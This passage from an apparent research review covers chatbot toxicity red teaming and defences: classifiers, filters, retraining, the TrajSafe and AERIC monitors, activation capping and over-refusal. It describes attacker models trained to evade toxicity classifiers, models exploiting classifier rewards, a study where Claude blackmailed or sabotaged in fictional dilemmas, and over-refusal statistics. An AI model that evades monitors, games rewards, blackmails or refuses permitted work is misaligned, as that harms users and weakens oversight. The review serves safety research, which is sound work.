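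A study of toxicity could adapt existing methods. Sinha and colleagues controlled the errors in a history, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaces single replies, but both measure performance on tasks. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers with and without earlier context, both when someone tries to persuade it and when it only reads. A toxicity study could make the same comparison in steered and unsteered conversations.

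A serious limitation of replaying recorded messages is that the user can't react to the new replies. If a model's sympathy made the user angrier and the anger drew a worse reply, the replay would make this look like an effect of content. A second version of the experiment would have to change one reply mid-conversation and let a person continue from there.

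## Classifiers and filters that judge one message at a time

A developer can use a toxicity classifier to block users' messages before they reach the chatbot, or the chatbot's replies before they reach users. Often it is the same kind of classifier that the red team used to decide which replies were toxic. Suppose the developer and the red team use the same classifier, and it misses 30 of every 100 toxic replies. The red team counts the other 70. If the developer then uses the classifier to filter replies and repeats the test, the count falls to zero, but users would still receive the 30 it misses.

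Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity in research that relies on Perspective API. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. Researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate them. A classifier that had copied Perspective's mistakes would score well, because the evaluation would count those mistakes as correct.

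### What each classifier takes in and scores

Perspective API scores a short text without any information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It scores only the first 501 characters, roughly 80 English words, so an insult at the end of a long reply has no effect on the score. Its published documentation does not mention this limit.

Detoxify, which anyone can download, also scores toxicity. Its developers trained it on data that Jigsaw supplied for three public competitions, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

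Meta's Llama Guard is a language model further trained as a classifier. Its input is a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated, and the probability of the first word can serve as a score. In one example, a user's safe question about how to buy a tiger in America gets an unsafe reply telling him to steal one from a zoo.

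Llama Guard's standard categories leave out ordinary rudeness. The 14 categories NVIDIA lists for Llama Guard 4 include threats and hatred based on characteristics such as race or religion, but a chatbot that calls a user an idiot violates none of them. A developer who replaced Perspective with Llama Guard would therefore stop counting many plain insults unless the developer added a category for them. Hartmann and colleagues object that the definition of toxicity then depends on whoever writes the categories.

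### What replaces Perspective API

Perspective API is about to close and offers no direct help with migration, so researchers need a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues considered Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. They found that no available classifier comes with both a clear statement of what it measures and a fixed version that researchers can cite. OpenAI's service is free, for instance, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name.

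Some websites are moving to general language models instead. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the forum software company Discourse says that customers already use its AI moderation feature, which they can adapt to each community.

Changing the classifier can alter results considerably. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. When researchers rescored the same texts from RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models in a widely used benchmark.

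### False alarms

Automated red teaming rewards an attacker model for drawing out replies with high toxicity scores, so a harmless reply with a high score brings the same reward as real abuse. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker against a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. They found 196 prompts that produced replies their classifier labeled toxic.

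In one prompt, a user asked how to find out whether their cat was a good friend. Llama thanked the user and said that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient. The classifier scored this reply 0.9871, although it was hardly abusive, only wrong and slightly pompous.

Other high-scoring replies said that a dog and a cat can't live in the same house (0.9125), or that college football isn't a real activity (0.51). The classifier was trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The form of the replies may have raised their scores, since "they are not capable of" is a common way to demean a group of people. Not all the examples are false alarms. One reply said that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences, which is demeaning even if Llama only made a mistake.

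Comparable experiments in the paper used about 40,000 prompts. With that many, a classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of replies would produce 200 false alarms even if the model never wrote anything toxic. Training on the scores can push the number higher, because the attacker learns to repeat whatever caused a false alarm. Sixteen people made 100 attempts against the same model, and none drew a reply scoring above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of how strong automated red teaming is. But the attacker only needed a high score, so it could succeed through false alarms, while the people were trying to get abusive replies.

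To check whether its attackers were exploiting a single classifier, the team used two other classifiers to score replies from another model, Dolly. Their scores correlated closely with the original ones (0.95 and 0.92), but classifiers can share mistakes. The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative, and the table shows how GPT-4 and the original classifier each judged the replies.

| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
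|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

The classifier and GPT-4 agreed on about 76% of replies. But the classifier flagged 44.5% of all replies as toxic, and GPT-4 disagreed on 47% of those (20.9% of all replies). GPT-4 judged them not toxic even though its instructions counted anything that could make anyone uncomfortable as toxic.

Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. From the table, the classifier's precision is 0.53 and its recall is 0.87. Hong and colleagues report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, but these appear to be the recall and precision, respectively, for the non-toxic replies.

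When Si and colleagues compared Perspective with their own labels, its precision was also 0.53, and its recall was 0.64. They report 92.9% agreement as well, but agreement can be high simply because most texts are harmless. If both results come from the same labels, about 8% of the texts were toxic, and a program that called every text harmless would have agreed with the researchers 92% of the time.

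False positives and false negatives partly cancel out in a count of toxic replies. At these rates, 100 flagged replies include 53 toxic ones, and Perspective misses about 30 others. The true total is then about 83, fairly close to 100, although Perspective misclassifies many individual replies.

False alarms can also cause a filter to block harmless messages from some groups of users more than others. An early version of Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, and later studies found that it flagged African-American English too often.

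### Implicit toxicity and missing context

Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service each missed 96.69% of the implicitly toxic replies that Wen and colleagues got from GPT-3.5-turbo. The best of the five classifiers tested, an older OpenAI language model prompted to judge the replies, still missed 58.47%.

Wen and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to write replies that were even harder to detect. In outline, the reward was

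$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \alpha P(\text{toxic} \mid x,y)$$

where $R$ is high when reply $y$ to message $x$ is implicitly toxic, $P$ is a classifier's toxicity score and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that score. Before this training, the classifier missed 64.29% of the model's toxic replies, and afterwards it missed 90.16%. The four classifiers that played no part in the reward also missed more. When the team left out $R$, the share of replies that people judged toxic fell from 58.84% to 20.90%, because the model could earn a good reward simply by being polite.

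The team also trained a new classifier on 4,000 labelled toxic replies from the two models, together with older data. It caught 82.32% of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies and 78.69% of the trained Llama's, whereas the classifier used in the reward had caught 35.91% and 9.84%. This shows that classifiers can learn to detect implicit toxicity, but the test replies came from the same two models as the new training examples. The comparison also gives only recall, which doesn't measure how often a classifier flags harmless replies.

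Newer classifiers have the same weakness. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes a study in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors, and ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified them as harmless.

A classifier designed for implicit toxicity can help, but it may cause more false alarms. *IF-GUIDE* measures implicit toxicity with a classifier trained on ToxiGen because Detoxify was trained mostly on explicit examples. This appears to be the classifier that scored the reply about the cat 0.9871.

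A classifier that scores each reply alone can also miss toxicity that depends on context. It cannot tell, for example, that "I think so" endorses a racist remark. Llama Guard's input can include the remark, so it may catch the endorsement. Lack of context also causes false alarms, such as when Perspective labels replies that oppose hate speech as hateful.

### Toxic requests in mild wording

People on social media mostly state their views, but chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a request for hateful text may contain no hateful words. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 first messages from users of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023. Researchers labelled 7.1% of them toxic, including some jailbreaks. The table shows how well several classifiers detected the toxic messages. RoBERTa is a small language model that the team trained as a classifier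 in two ways.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Perspective was usually right when it flagged a message, but it flagged very few, partly because of the 0.7 threshold. To save labour, the team had treated messages scoring below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, only 1 of 48 toxic messages scored below that, so most toxic messages must score between 0.037 and 0.7. But lowering the threshold to 0.037 would flag about 39% of all messages, and fewer than one in five of those would be toxic.

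Training on real chatbot messages worked much better than training on older datasets. Some of that advantage may not carry over to other chatbots, since the training and test messages came from the same site in the same two weeks.

Lin and colleagues also tried to identify toxic requests from Vicuna's replies alone, which lowered recall to 58.7%. The task was to recognise toxic requests, so the lower recall isn't evidence against output filters. A toxic request can get a polite refusal, which an output filter should let through.

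### Which filter suits which route

An input filter judges the user's message, and an output filter judges the reply. A perplexity filter is an input filter that blocks unlikely text. The table shows what each can do against the four routes.

| Route | Input filter | Output filter | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly harmful prompt | Works well on open requests, but may block a moderator's translation | Catches explicit abuse, but also abuse in legitimate fiction or translations | Little use, since most such requests are fluent |
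| Harmless-looking prompt | Has almost nothing to detect | Catches explicit abuse and misses much implicit toxicity | Stops only strange text from automated searches |
| Steered conversation | May catch late, openly hostile messages | May catch the final reply if it is toxic by itself | Little use |
| Unsteered conversation | Usually has nothing to detect | Catches insults, but may pass affectionate encouragement of a delusion | Little use |

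Perplexity filters are the easiest to defeat because an attacker can learn to write fluently. Hong and colleagues penalised their attackers for gibberish in some experiments, and most of the resulting prompts passed the gibberish classifier. A filter strict enough to stop ASTPrompter's prompts would also stop most hostile prompts written by people, which were less fluent, and probably many harmless messages with typing errors.

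### A million messages

Single-prompt tests would have missed 82% of the openings, which Chen and colleagues describe as "considered safe by existing tools". Those tests judged the chatbot's reply rather than the opening message, but the remaining 18% can still illustrate the share of openings an input filter might catch.

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 messages lead to toxic replies. An input filter that catches 18% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest stops 180 toxic replies and blocks 9,990 harmless messages. The table compares this filter with an output filter that has the same false-alarm rate but catches 70% of toxic replies. The last row uses NVIDIA's figures for Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on English text, which are 69% recall and an 11% false-alarm rate.

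| Filter | Toxic replies stopped | Toxic replies that get through | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 180 | 820 | 9,990 |
| Output filter, invented rates | 700 | 300 | 9,990 |
| Output filter, Llama Guard 4's rates | 690 | 310 | 109,890 |

The last figure is probably too high for ordinary use, since everyday replies should be easier to recognize as harmless than those in a safety test. Llama Guard 4's test also covers harmful output in general, not only toxic output. Still, the figure shows how quickly a modest rate of false alarms adds up when toxic replies are rare.

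An output filter does better here because the evidence is in the reply. The same message can also draw both good and bad replies. One unfinished sentence from RealToxicityPrompts drew toxic text from Llama in 27 of 100 runs, so an input filter that blocked it would have prevented 73 acceptable continuations. An output filter can block only the bad ones and have the model try again. Hong and colleagues object that repeated attempts use too much computing power and may never produce an acceptable reply. That would be a serious problem for a prompt that nearly always draws abuse, but at a 27% failure rate, a model with a perfect filter would need only about 1.4 attempts on average.

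Input filters can still be more effective against openly harmful requests. According to NVIDIA's page, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did in some internal tests of Llama Guard 4, but it also increased refusals more. An input filter blocks a harmful request even if the model would have answered it safely.

An output filter still fails when its classifier can't recognise the toxicity. The 300 toxic replies that get through in the example include these failures, and most are probably stereotypes, insinuations and agreement with toxic users, because those are the hardest to detect. If a reply only makes sense in the context of the whole conversation, the filter has to read the whole conversation.

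### Three defences tested on older chatbots

Si and colleagues tested three defences against harmless-looking queries from ToxicBuddy. The first is a safety filter, a classifier that replaces unsafe text with a marker. The second is distillation, which trains a smaller chatbot to imitate a larger one in the hope that it will pick up less of the larger one's toxicity. The third trains a chatbot on SaFeRDialogues, about 10,000 conversations in which people respond to uncivil remarks and restore a pleasant tone. Chen and colleagues tested the first two in steered conversations.

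The middle column shows the share of all queries that were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply. The last column shows the share of five-turn conversations with any toxic reply.

| Defence | Single queries | Steered conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter, BlenderBot-large | 6.67% to 0.80% | 33% to 2% |
| Safety filter, DialoGPT (large version in conversations) | 8.27% to 2.93% | 41% to 9% |
| Safety filter, BlenderBot-small | Not tested | 60% to 10% |
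| Distillation, BlenderBot-large to medium | 6.67% to 3.27% | 33% to 5% |
| Distillation, BlenderBot-large to small | Not tested | 33% to 60% |
| SaFeRDialogues, BlenderBot-large | 6.67% to 2.77% | Not tested |

The filter reduced toxicity most in both studies. Distillation was unreliable, since the medium chatbot was safer than the large one but the small one was much worse. Size and training data may matter more than distillation.

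Perspective classified the replies that remained after filtering, so the results depend on its errors as well as the filter's. Some of DialoGPT's remaining 2.93% may be false alarms, and the figures would not include implicit toxicity that both classifiers missed.

Si and colleagues say that the filter made the chatbots significantly less useful, because users who sent harmless messages got no proper answer. They don't measure this loss, which would depend on how many acceptable replies the filter blocked and on whether the chatbot then tried again or just showed the marker. For distillation, they report that the smaller chatbot's replies to safe messages had a perplexity of 27.3, compared with 28.0 for the larger one's, so the two were about equally fluent. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a reply is dull or wrong.

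## Retraining the model and monitoring whole conversations

A filter leaves the chatbot unchanged, and most filters check one message at a time. Developers can also retrain the model on the failures a red team finds, or add a monitor that tracks the whole conversation and intervenes before the model replies.

### Retraining on a red team's findings

Hardy and colleagues tried a simple version of retraining in their January 2025 paper on ASTPrompter, their attacker model that looks for likely prompts. They had the trained attacker and an untrained model each continue the same ordinary Reddit conversations. They then used direct preference optimisation to train GPT-2 to favour the untrained model's text over the attacker's.

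The team tested the retrained GPT-2 against two attackers, one built from GPT-2 and one from the small model TinyLlama, with starting prompts from two datasets. The table shows average Detoxify scores before and after retraining.

| Starting prompts and attacker | Target's own replies | Prompt and reply together |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 0.181 to 0.103 | 0.644 to 0.606 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, TinyLlama | 0.082 to 0.046 | 0.239 to 0.204 |
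| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, GPT-2 | 0.367 to 0.216 | 0.981 to 0.973 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, TinyLlama | 0.160 to 0.076 | 0.494 to 0.436 |

The target's own replies became 45% less toxic on average, but the combined scores fell by only 1% to 15%. They fell less because they include the attacker's text, which retraining the target can't change. In the third row, that text was probably toxic enough to keep the score near 1 whatever GPT-2 replied. This means that many of the test prompts were openly hostile, so the experiment is weak evidence about harmless-looking ones.

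Detoxify supplied the attacker's reward and also scored the results. GPT-2 may have learned mainly to avoid the profanity that Detoxify detects, and could still produce stereotypes and insinuations that Detoxify misses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) raises this problem for safety training in general. When a classifier supplies the reward, the model can score well by exploiting the classifier's errors.

The two attackers had also finished training before GPT-2 was retrained. A new attacker trained against the improved GPT-2 might find prompts that still elicit toxic output, so a developer would have to repeat the cycle to know how much protection remains.

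### Does training on one route protect against another?

Much safety training uses single prompts. *ShallowDefend* argues that the resulting defences do little against steered conversations, because the user may never send an overtly harmful message. It also cites research finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal would begin, and that a model that has started to comply tends to continue. This suggests another reason the defences do little, since after several helpful answers a model may be more likely to start its next reply helpfully too.

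Training on steered conversations seems to work better against steered attacks. *MUSE* (2025) used automated attacks on Llama-3-8B to produce training conversations, then trained that model, a larger Llama and a Qwen model on them. This reduced the success of three kinds of multi-turn attack by up to 24% compared with standard preference training. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that training on steered conversations also made single-prompt attacks less successful, probably because steered conversations often end with a harmful request made fairly openly, so the training also teaches the model to refuse those.

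These results all concern harmful output under attack. The best evidence on the broader question of whether good behaviour carries over to new situations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of misbehaviour rather than toxicity. The study put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

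The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example replies also discussed the model's values and ethics. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without removing much of it.

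In another dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the test because Claude had no decision to make. Training on them produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like cases, with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did better in the audits.

Anthropic's earlier safety training is a practical example of poor transfer. It consisted almost entirely of chats, which was enough when people mostly used the models to chat, but it didn't prevent misbehaviour when Claude 4 models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks.

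If toxicity follows the same pattern, a developer who retrains a model on a red team's prompts and then tests it on similar ones could see a large improvement that doesn't extend to other routes. A safer check would keep one whole route out of the training data. For example, a developer could train on overtly harmful prompts and steered conversations, then count insults in ordinary conversations. Training the model to explain why it shouldn't condemn a user's absent flatmate might also transfer better than training it on polite replies, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

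### A monitor that advises the model

Guo and colleagues, who built the HarmAmp benchmark of malicious multi-turn goals, also built a monitor called TrajSafe. It is a language model with three billion parameters, small enough to run alongside a larger chatbot. Before each reply, it reads the user's messages, the chatbot's earlier replies and its own earlier advice. Nobody tells it what the user wants. It can stay silent or give the chatbot an instruction, and its possible actions fall into five families:

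- **Engage:** let the chatbot answer normally, sometimes with a safety note.
- **Probe:** ask what the request means, what the user's role is or where the conversation is going.
- **Shape:** answer in more general terms, or leave out the dangerous part.
- **Divert:** suggest a safer goal, send the user to a specialist, or refuse one part and offer help with another.
- **Hard refuse:** decline without offering an alternative.

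In one of the paper's examples, a parent wants to hide spyware on a teenager's phone. The monitor intervenes in the two turns that ask for secret surveillance but not in the three about open parental controls, which shows that it can let a conversation recover after a bad request. The example gives little evidence that the monitor can detect hidden intent, because the parent says the surveillance is meant to be secret.

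#### The reward for intervening

TrajSafe learns through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = (1-\lambda)(1-h) + \lambda s$$

where $h$ is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for the harmfulness of the finished conversation, $s$ measures whether the monitor intervened about the right number of times, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the user's goal is malicious, $s$ is 0 when the monitor never intervenes and 1 when it intervenes once or twice, and it loses 0.3 for each further intervention, down to a minimum of 0. If the goal is harmless, $s$ is 1 when the monitor stays silent. Otherwise it is 0.3 times the share of turns in which the monitor stayed silent.

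Suppose a malicious user talks to the chatbot for five turns, the monitor intervenes in three of them, and the conversation ends with $h = 0.1$. Then $s$ is 0.7, and the reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. If the monitor had not intervened and the conversation had ended with $h = 0.9$, the reward would have been 0.05.

This reward is poorly suited to unsteered conversations. The user's goal is harmless, so every intervention counts as a mistake, even if the chatbot is encouraging a delusion. In a five-turn conversation, one intervention that removed all the harm would receive a reward of 0.62. Not intervening would receive a higher reward unless $h$ were above 0.76. The harmless training examples were legitimate requests that sounded risky, so the monitor was probably trained on few conversations that turn harmful despite the user's harmless goal.

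#### Results on harm and over-refusal

Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on HarmAmp's 132 malicious test scenarios and 146 harmless ones. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-oss-safeguard, the safety classifier that reduced harm most. Each cell gives the share of malicious conversations with harmful output, then the share of harmless conversations with an unnecessary refusal.

| Target model | No added defence | GPT-oss-safeguard | TrajSafe |
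|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.36% / 8.90% | 29.55% / 55.48% | 9.85% / 11.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.42% / 21.23% | 14.39% / 62.33% | 0.76% / 21.92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.39% / 12.33% | 6.06% / 53.42% | 0.76% / 15.07% |

TrajSafe greatly reduced harmful output and added unnecessary refusals in only one to four of the 146 harmless conversations, depending on the model. The harmless scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the refusal rates would probably be lower in everyday use.

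TrajSafe and the classifier both received the whole conversation, so that can't explain TrajSafe's advantage. When the classifier flagged a message, the chatbot got a standard warning, whereas TrajSafe could choose its advice and had learned when to give it. This training mattered a great deal, since a version without the reinforcement learning stage still left harmful output in 40.91% of Llama's malicious conversations.

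The monitor also worked, though less well, on scenarios from a separate benchmark, AgentHarm, where it reduced Llama's rate from 73.08% to 15.38%. It raised the average time per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, compared with 18.3 seconds for GPT-oss-safeguard.

An external monitor may also reduce a model's abilities less than retraining does. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, scored 9 percentage points lower than the original on a test of general knowledge and 10.6 points lower on following instructions over several turns. With the TrajSafe monitor, the original model's scores fell by 0.2 and 1.1 points on the same tests. The comparison covers only one retrained model and doesn't measure how much safety the extra training added.

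Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might learn to evade the monitor. The results give no separate rate for insults or hate speech.

### Warning signs inside the model

TrajSafe acts before the chatbot writes its reply, so it can detect only what the conversation has revealed so far. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the chatbot's activations while the reply is being generated. It is meant to warn of harm before the harm becomes visible in the text, especially when the harm is implicit.

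At each token, the AERIC monitor combines three scores:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

Here $f_t$ estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, and $c_t$ is evidence that the reply is supportive or sets sensible limits. Without $c_t$, a sympathetic answer about suicide might be mistaken for harmful text because of its subject. $r_t$ measures whether the activations have moved in an unsafe direction relative to those for the prompt. The developers learned that direction from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the influence of $c_t$ and $r_t$.

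To avoid reacting to one unusual token, the monitor uses a running average:

$$m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

If $g$ jumps from 0 to 1, the average reaches 0.3 after one token and about 0.66 after three. The monitor gives a warning when $m_t$ crosses a threshold.

The main results use AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe reply gets a higher score than a random safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AERIC, using activations from Qwen3-8B, scored 0.714 on DiaSafety, the dataset of replies that can be unsafe because of their context, and 0.858 on a dataset of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate four-billion-parameter classifier that also judges replies as they appear, scored 0.683 and 0.822. On DiaSafety, AERIC ranked the safe reply as riskier in about 29 of every 100 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The 95% confidence intervals for the two monitors overlapped on both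 datasets.

These scores come from the end of each reply, so they measure how well AERIC detects implicit harm, not how well it anticipates it. The evidence for early warnings comes from a separate test with harmful requests, in which AERIC gave a warning within 64 tokens in 47% to 74% of cases across two chat models and two sets of requests. On one set, it gave a warning within the first eight tokens for 57.5% of Qwen's replies, and within 64 tokens for 64.4%. A reply has barely started after eight tokens, so the monitor may mostly be recognising the request. The test also counted warnings without establishing that each reply would have been harmful.

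AERIC is still attractive because it adds little delay. It uses activations the chatbot has already computed, so it increased response time by only 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. A developer could run it throughout long conversations, though the paper doesn't include tests on these. The paper also leaves open what to do after a warning, and cutting off a reply to somebody in distress could also cause harm.

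### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues change the activations instead of just reading them. Their assistant axis runs between a model's normal assistant character and the average of the other roles it can play. Activation capping limits how far the model can move away from the assistant end. At each chosen layer, or stage of the model's computation, it makes the change

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

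where $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is the limit. If the position is above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below $\tau$, the formula raises it exactly to $\tau$.

For example, let $v$ be (1, 0), $h$ be (0.5, 3) and $\tau$ be 2. The position along the axis is 0.5, which is 1.5 below $\tau$, so the activations become (2, 3). The second number doesn't change because $v$ is zero in that coordinate. In a real model, this leaves most of the information in the activations unchanged.

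To choose $\tau$, the team recorded positions from many replies in which each model either acted normally or played a role. They tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these positions as limits on different groups of layers. The 25th percentile best balanced preventing harmful replies with preserving ability. They used it at eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

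#### Prompts that assign a hostile persona

The main test used 1,100 overtly harmful prompts presented as role-play, each combining a question with a persona likely to comply, such as an author who argues for the subjugation of women. Without a persona, the questions drew harmful replies only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Adding the personas raised the rate to between 65.3% and 88.5% across three models.

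Lu and colleagues tested capping on two of the models, Qwen and Llama. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With that reduction, a model that started in the range above would still give harmful replies about 26% to 35% of the time. The team chose the capping settings partly based on results on this kind of prompt, so the reduction could be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

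None of the four ability tests measured how well the models write fiction. The instruction-following test includes some requests for stories and poems, but it checks only whether the model followed instructions, such as those on format and length. A novelist who wants dialogue for a convincing bully needs the model to move away from its assistant character, at least in style, and capping may make that harder. Capping doesn't prevent role-play altogether. In one case study, the capped Qwen still played an information broker but refused or redirected the unethical requests.

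#### Little evidence on unsteered conversations

The evidence that capping helps in unsteered conversations comes from replays of the three staged case studies on delusions, isolation and suicidal thoughts. In one replay, Qwen with capping discussed AI consciousness with appropriate caution instead of encouraging the user's theories. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the new replies were the best way to help a person at risk.

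Three conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, particularly since the team chose them because they had gone wrong. None of the three was about insults or threats. If capping works more widely, it would have a clear advantage over Microsoft's limit on turns, because it wouldn't have to end long conversations that were going well.

### Over-refusal and users who explain their purpose

Any of these defences can make a model too cautious, but a single refusal doesn't show how much that matters, because the user may be able to explain and get help in the next turn. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CarryOnBench, a set of 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, somebody asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course.

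A language model played the users in 5,970 conversations with 14 chat models. For each request, the team made a checklist, averaging 18 items, of harmless information that would help the user. The table shows how much of this information the models supplied.

| Condition | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 10.5% | 37.6% |
| One reply, purpose stated at the start | 25.2% | 72.1% |
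| Whole conversation, purpose never clarified | 15.3% | 49.6% |
| Whole conversation, purpose clarified later | 37.0% | 75.2% |

Thirteen of the models supplied more information when the user clarified the purpose later than when the user stated it at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the accumulated conversation works better than stating the purpose immediately. But the conversations averaged four replies, and the score counts an item supplied in any of them, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra replies. The last two rows are a fairer comparison and suggest that clarification does help. GPT-5.4, for instance, supplied 65.4% of the information with clarification and 42.8% without it.

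The share of conversations containing at least one harmful reply also rose with clarification, from 7.9% in first replies alone to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. More replies again mean more chances to fail, but that applies to all three models and can't easily explain why the increases differ so much. Claude became considerably more useful with only a small increase in harm, so a model can recover from over-refusal without giving up most of its caution.

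Conversations that began with a firm refusal ended with about the same average harm score as those in which the model helped from the start. This is a reason not to judge a defence by the model's first replies alone.

Users improved the next reply most by explaining their purpose, which raised its usefulness by 16.4 percentage points relative to the model's average. Complaining without giving new information lowered usefulness by 7.1 points and didn't make the reply safer. Brief acknowledgements such as "I see, okay" lowered it by 16.1 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become more cautious when users disengage, but a simpler explanation is that these messages contain no request.

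The simulated users had harmless purposes, but a model can't check that. A user who is steering a conversation may offer the same explanation about a marketing course, so training a model to accept explanations could make it easier to steer. TrajSafe's option to ask about the user's purpose doesn't solve this, since the user can lie. A lie told to get toxic text usually does less damage than one told to get dangerous instructions, because most people can write an insult without help. Developers can therefore trust the moderator who wants an abusive comment translated more readily than someone who wants to know how to make a weapon.

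### Defences by route

In the table below, "tested" means someone has measured the defence on that route, "inferred" means the judgement is based on how the defence works or on a related test, and "untested" means there is no direct evidence. Most of the tests measured harmful output, but those of filters on older chatbots and of retraining on GPT-2 measured toxicity.

| Defence | Overtly harmful prompt | Harmless-looking prompt | Steered conversation | Unsteered conversation |
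|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message filters | Tested: stop many open requests | Tested on older chatbots: output filters reduce toxic replies | Tested on older chatbots: output filters reduce toxic replies | Inferred: may stop insults but pass harmful agreement |
| Retraining on red-team findings | Tested: attacks succeed less often | Tested on GPT-2 only, with many hostile prompts included | Tested: attacks succeed less often | Untested |
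| Conversation monitor (TrajSafe) | Inferred: should work, since the harm is visible | Inferred: has little to detect before the reply | Tested: large fall in harmful output | Untested: its reward discourages intervention |
| Activation monitor (AERIC) | Tested: early warnings for 47% to 74% of requests | Inferred: may detect some replies that are unsafe in context | Untested | Untested |
| Activation capping | Tested: nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to hostile-persona prompts | Untested | Untested | Tested in three staged conversations only |
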